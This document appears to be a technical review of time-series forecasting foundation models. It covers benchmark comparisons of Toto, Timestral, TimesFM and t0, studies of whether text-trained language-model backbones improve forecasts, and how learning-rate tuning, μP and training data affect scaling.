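All four smaller models beat the large Toto on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. Timestral has a twelfth as many parameters as the large Toto, and its CRPS on GIFT-Eval is 6.3% lower. TimesFM-3's CRPS is 4.2% lower than Toto's, and t0-beta's is only 0.4% lower.

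The size of the lead depends heavily on the benchmark. On TIME, Timestral's lead shrinks to 3.2% and TimesFM-3's to 0.6%, while t0-beta is 2.9% behind Toto. Training data might explain part of this. Datadog trained Toto's base models without public forecasting data, whereas The Forecasting Company trained on public datasets, and Mistral used both real and artificial series in the last stage of training. Mistral's technical report doesn't list the real datasets, so readers can't check how closely they resemble the test series. Models trained on public data may have a larger advantage on GIFT-Eval, which draws on familiar sources, than on TIME, which avoids them.

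On fev-bench, much of the difference comes from outside information such as holidays, prices and weather forecasts. In The Forecasting Company's comparison, t0-beta beat the largest Toto on 29 of the 42 tasks that include such information but on only 17 of the other 58.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts series into eight groups by their structure. On the short-horizon tasks of GIFT-Eval, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in six groups and Toto 2.0 in the other two. In several groups, the two models' errors were within 2% of each other.

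### What a small model's lead implies

The models in these rankings differ in almost everything besides size, so the rankings don't establish that size doesn't matter. Comparing Timestral and Toto at similar sizes better separates the effect of size from these other differences. On GIFT-Eval, the 5-million-parameter Timestral has a CRPS of 0.4789 and the 4-million Toto 0.5242, so Timestral's error is 8.6% lower. Timestral's error is also 7.1% lower when the 28-million Timestral is compared with the 22-million Toto, and 7.4% lower when the 209-million Timestral is compared with the 313-million Toto.

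Toto's error does fall as the model grows, with CRPS dropping by 9.2% over a 600-fold increase in size. The difference between the two recipes is nearly as large as that whole gain, and several times as large as the 1.1% that Datadog gained by going from 313 million to 2.5 billion parameters. On TIME, the recipes differ less, by 3.7% to 6.5% at similar sizes, and Toto's total gain from size is 7.4%.

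A developer whose model has a few hundred million parameters and a mediocre recipe should therefore improve the recipe before enlarging the model. But a small Timestral beating a large Toto doesn't show that enlarging Toto was useless, because Timestral would have beaten a smaller Toto by more.

### Gains without extra parameters

Changing a model's recipe can reduce forecast error about as much as making the model much larger. The Forecasting Company's t0-beta and t0-gamma have the same number of parameters, but t0-gamma's CRPS on GIFT-Eval was 4.6% lower, according to Mistral's figures from mid-October. Toto's error on the same benchmark fell by 4.1% as the model grew from 22 million to 2.5 billion parameters.

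Giving a model more information can have a similar effect. Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha, an earlier model with 102 million parameters, on 30 fev-bench tasks with and without information known in advance, such as planned promotions. Supplying this information raised the model's skill score by 6.3 percentage points. Across all 100 tasks, the largest Toto scores 3.7 points more than the smallest. The two figures cover different tasks, and outside information is not always recorded, but where it is available, it is likely to improve forecasts more than a larger network would.

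Mistral's main design change in Timestral is to how the model learns to forecast far ahead. Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 train on sequences in which some runs of patches are blank. Suppose patch 2 is blank. The model must then forecast patch 3 from patches 0 and 1, which trains it to forecast two patches ahead. But patch 2 is still missing from its history when it forecasts patch 4. Timestral instead has two units for each patch during training, one with the observed values and one that stands for the forecast. It can therefore learn to forecast patch 3 without patch 2 and still use patch 2 for later forecasts. The change roughly doubles the number of units the model processes in training but adds almost no parameters.

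Mistral also changed the artificial training data and how the model handles outside information, and its technical report has no comparison of results with and without each change. The lead did not come from a larger network, but we can't tell from the scores which of the changes produced it.

*TW3Cast* (Rochet, 2026) ranked third of 130 entries on GIFT-Eval by average MASE rank in September 2026, without training a new foundation model. For each of the benchmark's 97 tasks, a fixed table selects a lightly fine-tuned version of Chronos-2, TiRex or Toto, or a blend of several models. The system's average rank was 19.4, compared with 33.8 for the best of the underlying models on its own. Rochet tuned and selected the models on the benchmark's training data, so the results are not directly comparable with those of zero-shot models. The two entries above it used agents or language models to produce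 or choose forecasts, so large models do appear at the top of the full leaderboard, though as part of a larger procedure.

Some critics are skeptical of pretrained forecasters of any size. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman (2026) accepts that these models make forecasts easier to produce but says that nobody has yet shown they are more accurate in general. Hyndman thinks papers often compare them with badly tuned statistical methods. This criticism doesn't affect comparisons between small and large foundation models, but it does mean that the top-ranked foundation model may not beat a carefully built statistical forecast on a particular company's data.

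### Timestral's own four sizes

Timestral is also a useful check on the skeptics, because Mistral trained it at four sizes with the same architecture and recipe.

| Parameters | GIFT-Eval, CRPS | TIME, CRPS | fev-bench, skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 0.4789 | 0.5445 | 46.2 |
| 28M | 0.4610 | 0.5344 | 48.4 |
| 123M | 0.4476 | 0.5253 | 50.2 |
| 209M | 0.4460 | 0.5223 | 50.4 |

Every increase in size improves every score. From the smallest model to the largest, a 40-fold increase, CRPS falls by 6.9% on GIFT-Eval and 4.1% on TIME. Skeptics can cite this model as proof that small forecasters win, but it is also evidence that size helps among models trained with the same recipe. That contradicts the strongest version of the skeptics' claim, that extra parameters do not improve forecasts at all.

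The last increase in model size improves the GIFT-Eval score by only 0.4%. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) presents the 123-million-parameter model as a sensible compromise, since it comes within 0.2% of the largest model's score in three quarters of the time. The last gain is small partly because the largest model has only 1.7 times as many parameters as the one below it. If each step is converted to an equivalent tenfold increase in parameters, the gains on GIFT-Eval are 5.1%, 4.5% and 1.5%, so returns seem to diminish there. On TIME, the same calculation gives 2.5%, 2.6% and 2.4%, with no sign of a slowdown.

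Mistral also tested the models on IND-Eval, a benchmark of 187 tasks from energy, manufacturing and transport. On this benchmark, the last increase in model size cut MASE, measured relative to the seasonal naive forecast, by 2.6%, from 0.663 to 0.646. The previous increase, which was more than fourfold, cut it by 4.2%. Larger models may have more to learn from finely sampled industrial data with many related series, but a single benchmark run by the model's developer is weak evidence for that.

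Mistral cites the gain from 123 million to 209 million parameters as a reason to train larger models. Toto's errors also fell steadily at these sizes and began to level off only above 313 million parameters, which is larger than any Timestral model so far. A Timestral model with a billion parameters would show whether a better recipe changes the size at which the gains start to fade.

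## Does training on text help with numbers?

Comparing forecasters built on language models of different sizes is informative only if the language model contributes to the forecast. If researchers can remove it without raising the error, any gain from a larger one must come from something else, such as the bigger input and output layers that a wider model needs. A lack of improvement is just as hard to interpret, because the forecaster may not be using its language model at all.

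### Removing the language model

Tan and colleagues ran the best-known test, on the forecasters Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, and built three simpler versions of each. The first had no language model and passed its inputs straight to the output layer. The second replaced the language model with one attention layer (the part of a transformer that compares inputs), and the third replaced it with one complete transformer block. The new layers started from random weights and trained with the rest of the forecaster. Using 13 datasets and two error measures gave 26 comparisons for each forecaster.

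The third column of the table counts a win whenever the best of the three simpler versions beat the original. The last column counts wins only for the version with no language model, based on the errors Tan and colleagues list.

| Forecaster | Parameters with and without the language model | Wins for the best simpler version | Wins for plain removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 6,642M and 0.2M | 26 of 26 | 16 of 26 (1 tie) |
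| CALF | 180M and 8M | 22 of 26 | 18 of 26 (1 tie) |
| OneFitsAll | 86M and 4M | 19 of 26 | 13 of 26 (2 ties) |

The scores in the third column exaggerate the case against the language models. If all four versions were equally accurate, the best of the three simpler ones would still beat the original about three quarters of the time, or in 19 or 20 of 26 comparisons. The OneFitsAll result is therefore what one would expect if the language model made no difference. It is fairer to compare each original only with the version that simply removes the language model. In that comparison, OneFitsAll wins as often as it loses, while Time-LLM and CALF lose more often than they win.

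Time-LLM's loss in all 26 comparisons also depends on how well Tan and colleagues reproduced the model. They used the original code and settings but often got higher errors than its developers had published. With the published errors, which cover eight of the datasets, Time-LLM would have beaten the best simpler version in nine of 16 comparisons and tied in two. Because this mixes results from two laboratories, it doesn't show that Time-LLM is better, but it does make the 26 losses look like less reliable evidence against it.

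Even matching the accuracy of a model without the language model is a poor result, given how much training time the language model adds. Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on the Weather dataset, and the version without a language model took about two.

On Weather, OneFitsAll had an MSE of 0.226 with GPT-2, 0.245 with GPT-2 removed, and 0.226 with a single attention layer in its place. This suggests that when GPT-2 helped, it did so by combining information from different patches, which a single layer not trained on text could do equally well. This may also explain a result that seems to contradict Tan's. In *Are Large Language Models Useful for Time Series Data Analysis?*, Tang and Ding (2024) removed GPT-2 from the same forecaster and found that error at a horizon of 96 rose by about 5% on both ETTh1 and Weather. They did not test a small layer not trained on text as a replacement.

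### Random weights, shuffled inputs and scarce data

Removing a language model takes away both its training and its structure. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues kept CALF's GPT-2 but replaced its learned weights with random ones. They compared four versions of CALF on eight datasets, again with two error measures. The version with random starting weights, trained from scratch on each dataset, had the lowest error in eight of the 16 comparisons. The standard version, with text-trained weights, had the lowest in three.

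That comparison was uneven, since the random network could adjust all its weights and the text-trained one could not. Comparing the other two versions is fairer because neither adjusted its GPT-2 weights. Here the text-trained network beat the random one in 14 of 16 comparisons, though usually by 3% or less. These results suggest that text training gives a slightly better fixed network, but that a developer can do at least as well by training a network on the data. This is narrower than Tan and colleagues' conclusion that training on text is unnecessary for forecasting.

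Another test shuffled the input values. This should greatly increase the error of a model that uses their order, and if language models are especially good at sequences, their error should rise more than that of their simpler versions. On ETTh1, a full shuffle raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and the errors of its simpler versions by 50% to 56%. On Illness, a dataset of weekly influenza figures, Time-LLM's error did rise more (99% against 73% to 77%), but CALF and OneFitsAll showed no such pattern. Illness has only 966 time steps, so a single odd result there is weak evidence.

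A language model might still be useful when there is little data to learn from. With 10% of the training data, CALF did worse than at least one simpler version in 12 of 14 comparisons. Time-LLM did better, with seven wins, six losses and a tie against a version with the language model removed. Its wins included MSE reductions of 11% on ETTh1 and 9% on ETTh2, which are among the smallest datasets. However, Tan and colleagues took Time-LLM's error figures for this test from its developers' paper, and the published figures tended to be lower than the ones they could reproduce.

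### The reply from AutoTimes

Liu and colleagues, who developed AutoTimes, replied that these forecasters use language models badly because they produce the whole forecast in one step. They ran the same removals on AutoTimes, which forecasts patch by patch. On Electricity at a horizon of 96, the MSE was 0.129 with the language model and 0.171 without it, so it was 25% lower with the model. On ETTh1 the difference was small, with an MSE of 0.360 with the model and 0.365 without it.

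The Electricity result shows that AutoTimes depends on its language model. It is weaker evidence that the training on text is responsible, because removing the language model also cuts off most of the four-week history. In Time-LLM, the output layer still receives every patch without the language model, but in AutoTimes the small input and output layers handle one patch at a time, and only the language model connects the patches. Without it, the forecaster must predict the next 96 hours from only the last 96 hours and the date. Those four days are less than one weekly cycle, which probably matters a great deal for predicting customers' electricity use.

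PatchTST, which was not trained on text, gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from text training. When it forecast step by step, as AutoTimes does, its average error on Electricity was between those of AutoTimes with GPT-2 and with LLaMA-7B. Those averages cover four horizons, so they aren't directly comparable with the removal test, but they suggest that a network trained only on numbers can recover most of the accuracy AutoTimes loses in that test.

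### Why small files are a poor test

Critics of Tan's experiment have also objected to its data. Zhang, Feng and Li (2025), in *From Text to Time?*, argued that when researchers train and test on one small dataset, the new input and output layers can learn it with almost no help from the model between them. They demonstrated this with three versions of GPT-2. One kept its text training, one had been trained on a large collection of time series, and one had weights set so that it passed its input through nearly unchanged. After they trained new input and output layers for each version on small public datasets, all three forecast about equally well. The test didn't detect a benefit even from training on time series, so it is unlikely to detect one from training on text.

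Testing on a new dataset doesn't isolate the language model's contribution if the added layers were trained on only one dataset. With a frozen language model, layers trained on the Electricity dataset forecast ETTh1 with a mean absolute error of 0.400, about as well as layers trained on ETTh1 itself (0.402). Layers trained on exchange rates had an error of 0.674. The language model was the same each time, so the differences mostly reflect how closely the training dataset resembles ETTh1.

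Zhang, Feng and Li therefore trained the layers on about 100 million samples from many fields. They compared a frozen, text-trained GPT-2 with a network of the same design trained on those time series, and tested both on seven datasets that neither had seen. This better test revealed some promise in the language model, but its contribution was small and its accuracy limited. *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, a later version of the work, concludes that the language model does not consistently beat models trained on large collections of time series.

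### Whether numbers reach what the model knows

A language model might hold useful knowledge that goes unused in forecasting. Time-LLM translates patches into word vectors, a step called alignment, which is meant to prevent this. To test whether alignment works, *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) gave the language models random weights. The random version of Time-LLM had lower error than the pretrained one on every dataset. The paper suggests that alignment may leave LLaMA's language knowledge largely inactive, and that large models also tend to overfit such sparse data.

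If alignment worked as intended, the words should affect the forecasts too. *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025) randomly replaced growing shares of the text in such forecasters. With all of it replaced, the MSE on ETTh1 at a horizon of 96 rose only from 0.377 to 0.384, and the average over four horizons on ETTh2 hardly changed. Small effects are to be expected when a forecaster is trained on one file, because it gets nearly the same description every time and can learn little from it.

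Writing the numbers out as digits avoids the translation but creates another weakness. *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted language models with specialized forecasters and found that small amounts of noise can break the language models' forecasts. This may be because a repeated pattern is easy to continue when the digits match exactly, and noise changes the digits. Most real series are noisy, so skill at continuing clean patterns may not carry over to them.

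### Training on many datasets at once

The strongest evidence that text training helps comes from the largest experiment. In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu and colleagues trained forecasters on 55 datasets together, about eight billion observations in total, and kept seven others for testing. The forecasters used all the layers of GPT-2, whereas many earlier designs kept only the first few. Each forecaster also received a short written description of the dataset, along with the minimum, maximum and median of the history.

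One design keeps GPT-2 frozen and adds a layer that expresses each patch in terms of word vectors. The other adjusts GPT-2 itself during training. The table gives the frozen design's MSE, averaged over four horizons.

| Dataset | Text-trained | Random weights | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seen in training* | | | |
| Electricity | 0.168 | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| Traffic | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
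| Weather | 0.225 | 0.244 | 0.240 |
| Exchange rates | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| *New* | | | |
| PEMS (road traffic) | 0.256 | 0.270 | 0.275 |
| Solar power | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| NASDAQ (shares) | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |
| ZafNoo (sap flow in plants) | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 |

The text-trained version had the lowest MSE on six of the ten familiar datasets, and plain removal was better on the other four, including Electricity and Traffic. The text-trained version was also best on six of the seven new datasets. Text training therefore seems to matter more on unfamiliar data, which Tan's experiment did not test.

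The column for random weights overstates the benefit of text training. A frozen random network did worse on average than no network, apparently because it scrambles the input and nothing can undo that. When Qiu and colleagues let the random network train, the advantage of text training on NASDAQ shrank from 62% to 6%. In this fairer comparison, text training still gave the lower error on five of the seven new datasets.

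Much of the benefit also depends on the written description. Averaged over the new datasets, the frozen design had an MSE of 0.524 with the description, 0.673 without it, and 0.761 with the language model removed altogether. Omitting the description therefore eliminated more than 60% of the language model's advantage, although NASDAQ and a wind-power dataset dominate these averages. The descriptions contain three statistics as well as words, so they may help partly by restoring information about the level of a series that the usual rescaling removes. Giving the same statistics to a version without a language model would show how much the language model's reading of the description matters.

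Qiu and colleagues also trained a small router that sent each patch either through the language model or around it. In the frozen design, the router sent 21% of patches from Traffic through the model but 75% of those from PEMS. Both datasets record road traffic, but only Traffic was in the training data. When the language model's weights were random, the share for PEMS fell to 15%. This fits the idea that a forecaster can handle familiar series with its simple layers and gets more from the language model on unfamiliar ones. They also found that text training helped more on series whose behavior drifts over time, in both real and artificial data.

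### A head start or a lasting advantage

Training on text could help a network learn faster, reach a lower final error, or both. If it only speeds up learning, a developer with enough time series data doesn't need it.

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, compared two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, one already trained on text and one that started with random weights. They trained both to forecast on the GIFT-Eval training collection, with each value sorted into one of 1,024 bins. When training updated all the weights, the random copy needed 6.8 times as many steps to reach the same error. By step 4,096, though, the two had similar errors. Each had then processed about half a million stretches of data, which is a small amount for a time-series foundation model.

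The text-trained copy still had to learn to forecast. Without further training, Qwen3-0.6B had a forecast error (CRPS) of 213.5 when asked to predict the next step of a series written as digits, compared with 11.9 for the classical method ARIMA. Qwen3-0.6B is a very small language model, so this result doesn't contradict GPT-3's much better zero-shot forecasts.

In an earlier experiment, text training gave a lasting advantage. Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, trained versions of Google's language model T5 on a large public collection of time series, starting from either random or text-trained weights. The randomly initialized networks stopped improving early, while the text-trained ones kept improving until training ended. Text training stayed ahead under most of the learning rates and batch sizes the team tried on its middle-sized model. The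 two experiments share several researchers but use different networks and data, and neither shows why the randomly initialized network caught up in only one of them. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* also notes that the developers of Chronos, who used T5 too, had found only limited gains from starting with text-trained weights.

Starting from a model with better language skills did not always improve forecasts. Riachi's team also tried Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, which does better on language tasks. It forecast worse than ordinary T5 throughout training, and worse than the random network for the first six million tokens. Gruver and colleagues had found that chat training also hurt forecasts in LLMTime.

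### What a network might carry over from text

Roger and colleagues think that training on text gives a network internal patterns that resemble time series. To look for them, they fed Wikipedia passages to the frozen Qwen model and used one linear formula to turn its internal state at each word into a number, so that each passage produced a curve. They trained the formula to make the curves look like real time series, without specifying which passage should match which series. The curves from 1,920 passages had 686 different real series as their closest matches. That number fell to 54 when the model had random weights, and to four when the text-trained model was given random words.

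These curves had some predictive value. For each of 500 real series, the team found the curve that best matched the first half and used the rest of that curve as a forecast. The average MSE was 16% lower than that of repeating the last value. The method was more accurate on only 37% of the series, but its gains there were large enough to outweigh its losses elsewhere. Roger and colleagues have shown that a text-trained network contains shapes like those in real data, but not that it uses them to forecast.

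Their measurements of training give a more direct reason for the head start. At each step, every series in a batch pulls the weights in some direction. In the randomly initialized network, these directions had almost nothing in common until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the error began to fall only then. In the text-trained network, the directions were similar from the first step.

Training on text may help with forecasting only because it leaves a model's weights better scaled. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that a frozen, text-trained GPT-2 consistently beats a frozen random one. The paper suggests that text may teach general ways of processing a sequence, such as linking distant elements, or that training of any kind may scale the weights so that signals pass through many layers without fading or growing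 too large. It proposes rescaling a random network so that its layers stretch and shrink signals as the trained ones do. If the rescaled network forecast as well as the text-trained one, there would be little reason to credit the text.

### Does a larger text model help more?

The evidence that text training helps is strongest when a forecaster learns from many datasets and is then tested on unfamiliar or drifting series, especially with a written description. It is also strongest when training is too short for a randomly initialized network to match its accuracy. When a forecaster is trained and tested on one public dataset, a small layer that starts untrained usually does as well as the language model. Most published size comparisons use this setup, so they are weak evidence for or against larger language models.

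Riachi and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether the benefit of text training grows with model size. They trained T5 models with 60 million, 220 million and 770 million parameters, starting each size from both text-trained and random weights. Larger models had lower error when they started from text-trained weights, but higher error when they started from random ones. Text training therefore helped larger models more, as the case for language models predicts. But the advantage of the larger text-trained models shrank as training continued. The team also tuned its settings only at the middle size, which may have hurt the largest model trained from random weights.

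Qiu and colleagues did not find that a larger language model helped. In their frozen design, the average MSE on new datasets was 0.524 with GPT-2, 0.541 with a Qwen-3 model of 0.6 billion parameters and 0.529 with one of 1.7 billion. All three did far better than the design without a language model, which had an MSE of 0.761. However, they tested removing or randomizing the language model only with GPT-2, and both Qwen models come from a different family than GPT-2.

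None of these studies has compared results with the language model intact, randomized and removed at every size within one family, with settings tuned for each case. Without that comparison, a lower error from a larger language model can't be credited to what it learned from text.

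## Is the obstacle the training method or the data?

Enlarging similar transformers has produced opposite results. Error rose when Qiu and colleagues enlarged forecasters trained on one public dataset at a time, and it mostly fell when Datadog enlarged Toto 2.0. There are three main explanations for why larger models sometimes fail to reduce error. Researchers may have tuned the large models badly. The training data may be too scarce or too uniform for a larger model to learn more from it. Or most layers of a large forecaster may learn nothing useful.

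Depending on the explanation, the remedy may be better settings, more varied data or a smaller network. The explanations can also overlap, because poor tuning or scarce data could leave the layers idle.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), a paper on tuning large networks, explains the problem with a very small example. A network multiplies an input x by n pairs of weights and adds up the results:

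f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) x

At the start, the u's are random numbers of about size 1 and the v's of about size 1/√n. Some of the products uᵢvᵢ are positive and some negative, so they largely cancel, and the output has about the same size whatever the width n. One training step then adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ, where θ depends on the error and the learning rate. This adds θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x to the output. The squares are all positive, so they add up instead of canceling, and the change is about θnx. The same step therefore moves the output eight times as far at a width of 2,048 as at a width of 256, and a learning rate that suits the narrow network overshoots in the wide one.

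Lowering the learning rate for the whole network stops the overshoot, but some layers need less of a reduction than others and end up learning too slowly. In a test with a simple image classifier, the best rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. The narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results in the widest one or made its training fail.

Transformers trained on text had the same problem, and wider models did not always do better than narrower ones. The comparison used error on the training data, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. Poor settings alone can evidently make it look as if larger models don't help.

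The effect on the forecasting sweeps is harder to estimate. Qiu and colleagues used one learning rate for widths from 768 to 2,048, so even scaling it down in proportion to width would have lowered it only 2.7-fold. The right correction may be smaller, since Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that the best learning rates fall with width much more slowly than theory predicts.

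Small flaws in tuning could still hide a small gain. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) compares standard settings with width-adjusted ones on two language models of width 2,048. The adjusted settings lowered loss by 0.7% and 2.1%, even when each method used the best learning rate found for it. Toto's error on GIFT-Eval fell by only 1.1% between 313 million and 2.5 billion parameters, so a tuning flaw with a similar effect could cancel such a gain. Such a flaw would be less likely to produce the 5% rise in error in the number-trained family of Qiu and colleagues.

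### How u-μP carries settings from a small model to a large one

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each kind of layer its own learning rate and scale for its initial weights, so that a training step has about the same effect at any width. A developer can then find good settings on a small model, called a proxy, and copy them to a large one. In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, Hayou proved that for a basic type of network, the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as width grows under μP, but not under standard settings.

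Datadog used a variant from Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024), in *u-μP*. In the hidden layers, which hold most of a large model's parameters, it works like this:

1. Every weight starts as a random number of about size 1.
2. The network divides the weights by √width whenever it uses them, which keeps a layer's output about as large as its input.
3. Training also divides the learning rate for these weights by √width.

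Together, the two divisions shrink the effect of each update in proportion to width, which cancels the growth in the number of terms being summed. The developer can use one base learning rate at every width, because the effective step adjusts automatically, falling eightfold between widths of 256 and 2,048.

Blake and colleagues found that the best base learning rate for Llama-style language models stayed the same as width grew from 256 to 4,096. It changed slightly with longer training and larger batches, and more with depth. They therefore advise using a proxy model that differs from the large model mainly in width.

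The method reduces the compute needed for tuning but doesn't guarantee a better large model. Blake and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one using u-μP and a standard one whose learning rate they had lowered in proportion to width. The u-μP model scored higher on five of six benchmarks, mostly by about a point or less. Edwards and colleagues obtained smooth scaling curves for forecasters without μP by searching for the best learning rate at several model sizes.

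μP also does not carry over the settings that limit overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay. *Tensor Programs V* warns that μP may not be enough when fine-tuning a model on a small dataset. μP would probably help least in the sweeps on single public files.

### Toto 2.0's four-round search

Datadog's proxy had 10 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 256. Each trial trained it for 30,000 steps, which took a few hours, while the full-size models needed days. There were about 10^19 possible combinations of settings, so the team searched in four rounds and carried the best configuration from each round into the next:

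1. **Architecture:** how the network scales its attention, how often it compares different variables with each other, and how long a stretch of data to blank out in training.
2. **Data mix:** the shares of five sources, any of which could fall to zero.
3. **Optimizer:** the learning rate, weight decay and related settings.
4. **Decay:** how the learning rate falls at the end of training.

The second round produced Datadog's mix of 42.5% monitoring data and 57.5% synthetic data (series generated by a program), with no public data. Readings taken every ten seconds made up 20% of the whole mix, one-minute readings 7.5%, and readings at intervals of five minutes or more 15%.

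Public series may still be useful for training. The search found what helped a 10-million-parameter model in a short run, and a larger model might learn from sources that a small one can't use. When Datadog later fine-tuned the 2.5-billion-parameter model, 45% of the data came from public training collections and another 15% from GIFT-Eval's own training sets. *Toto 2.0* calls the contrast between the two mixes unintuitive and says the team arrived at them by experiment.

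The team also judged every trial by its error on GIFT-Eval's validation data. GIFT-Eval therefore influenced the recipe, so the results on TIME are a more independent test.

Datadog applied the winning configuration to all five model sizes without retuning. The largest model is eight times as wide as the proxy, four times as deep, and trained for 20 times as many steps. Blake and colleagues found that settings transfer less exactly across depth and training length than across width, so some of the leveling-off above 313 million parameters could come from settings that no longer suit the larger models. Datadog did not report a family of models trained with standard settings, so we can't tell how much u-μP contributed.

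A test by Dai and colleagues suggests that other forecasters show a similar trend without μP. They fitted their formula to 16 other released models and used it to predict the errors of the five Toto sizes. Averaged over horizons, the predictions were off by 1.09% with a history length of 2,048 and by 1.50% with 4,096. The other models probably didn't use μP, since Toto 2.0 was the first forecaster to do so, as far as its developers know. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in design and training data.

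### How much data each parameter gets

The sweeps differ far more in data than in tuning. The table shows the amount of training data per parameter for the largest model in each sweep.

| Sweep | Largest model | Data points | Points per parameter | Error as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, Traffic alone | 1.73B | 15.1 million | 0.009 | Rose, averaged over single files |
| Qiu and colleagues, 41 datasets | 1.73B | 6 billion | 3.5 | Rose |
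| Edwards and colleagues | 100M | 8.13 billion | 81 | Fell |
| Yao and colleagues | 100M | 17 billion | 170 | Fell |
| Toto 2.0 | 2.5B | 5.04 trillion | 2,000 | Fell, then nearly leveled off |

The figure for Toto counts every point the model processed, including repeats, while the others count distinct points. Even so, the sweeps where size helped had at least 20 times as much data per parameter as those where it didn't. This fits the data explanation, although five rows from such different experiments can't prove it.

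These ratios are harder to compare with text because the models group data points into patches. Toto's patches hold 32 values each, so its 2,000 points per parameter make only 63 patches. That is about three times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, whereas counting points would make it a hundred times. The models of Qiu and colleagues start a new 16-value patch every 8 steps, so their 3.5 points per parameter come to about 0.4 patches. Toto's ratio is nearly 600 times theirs in points but only about 145 times in patches.

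Neither unit measures how much there is to learn. A sensor read every ten seconds produces 8,640 values a day, or 270 of Toto's patches. Read hourly, it produces 24, too few to fill one patch. The finer record has 360 times as many points, but it covers the same day, and most of its values may be close to the ones before them. A word in a text is usually much harder to guess from its neighbors. A program generated more than half of Toto's points, and those can teach a model only the patterns that the program's rules produce. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 is therefore a poor guide to how much data a forecasting model needs.

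### Tests that varied the data

In one of two tests of the data explanation, Qiu and colleagues trained small and large models on 20% to 100% of each public dataset and kept the test data fixed. More data lowered the error of both, but the gap between them did not consistently narrow. The team concluded that more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. But they increased the data only fivefold, which on Traffic would take the largest model from about 0.002 values per parameter to 0.009, and we can't infer much from that about a thousandfold increase.

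They also trained both families on 41 datasets combined, with up to six billion observations from eight fields. The table gives the MAE on test data from datasets used in training and on eight datasets that were not.

| Size | Text-based, familiar | Text-based, new | Number-trained, familiar | Number-trained, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2986 | 0.624 | 0.2872 | 0.644 |
| Base | 0.2894 | 0.627 | 0.2986 | 0.662 |
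| Large | 0.2875 | 0.628 | 0.3006 | 0.682 |

When the models trained on the broader collection, the text-based family's MAE on familiar datasets fell by 3.7% from Small to Large, whereas it had risen by 14% when they trained on one file at a time. The number-trained family's MAE still rose, by 4.7%. On new datasets, the text-based family's error barely changed with size, while the number-trained family's rose by 6%.

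Qiu and colleagues concluded that the amount and variety of data contribute little to the problem, but the reversal in the text-based family is evidence against that. They used the same learning rate as before, so better tuning for each size can't explain the reversal. But most of the improvement comes at the switch from GPT-2 to Qwen-3, so Qwen-3, which has 40 times as many trainable parameters, may need more data than GPT-2. The benefit also didn't extend to new datasets.

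The result for the networks trained on numbers is harder to interpret. Those networks started from random weights and made at most three passes through the data. They also trained at the full learning rate from the first step, whereas Datadog raised the rate gradually when training Toto, a practice called warmup. Skipping warmup may have hurt large networks more than small ones. The rise in error could therefore come from the training method, or from a dataset that was still too small at 3.5 data points per parameter.

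### Synthetic series as a test of variety

With synthetic data, researchers can change how varied the training series are while keeping the network the same. *CauKer* (Xie, Feofanov and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that classify time series instead of forecasting them. Its generator draws random curves with trends and cycles, then passes them through a random set of cause-and-effect links to produce more curves.

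Xie and colleagues found that results improved in a regular way as the training set grew from 10,000 to 10 million synthetic series and the models grew from 1 million to 783 million parameters. Scaling was irregular with real classification datasets, which they think probably lack variety. This contrast is the most direct evidence that the data is the obstacle, but it may not carry over to forecasting, where much of the error may be noise.

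The type of synthetic data also mattered. A model called MOMENT averaged 59.2% accuracy after training on 100,000 series from the weakest generator, and 74.2% after training on the same number from CauKer. Generating more series may therefore help little if the generator is poor.

Earlier forecasting work was less favorable to synthetic data. *Towards Foundation Time Series Model* (2024) found that using only real series worked better, and *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Synthetic Data* (2025), a survey, reported that models trained only on synthetic series did worse than those trained on real ones. Datadog's search nevertheless produced a mix that was more than half synthetic. Better generators may explain the change. Toto 1.0 used generic random processes, while Toto 2.0's generator produces shifting trends, abrupt changes and dependencies over long periods.

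Synthetic data could also fill gaps in real collections. *Synthetic Series-Symbol Data Generation for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that these collections are unbalanced across fields, which can make a model much less accurate in fields with little data. For classification, *MantisV2* (2026) reports that training on 100,000 synthetic CauKer series worked at least as well as training on the same number of real ones.

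### Layers that contribute little

Qiu and colleagues favor the third explanation, that only a few layers of a large forecaster are useful. They measured how much each layer changed the vectors passing through it and how similar its attention heads were. In the 28-layer models, most layers barely changed the vectors, and their heads had nearly identical attention patterns.

The team then scored the layers, giving higher scores to those whose output differed from that of earlier layers and whose heads differed from each other. They kept the first layer, the last layer and the highest-scoring layers in between, deleted the rest, and fine-tuned the smaller network. They report that keeping 21% of the parameters improved accuracy by up to 12% and made forecasts up to 2.7 times as fast. (Their detailed results give the 21% as a share of layers, which isn't quite the same thing.)

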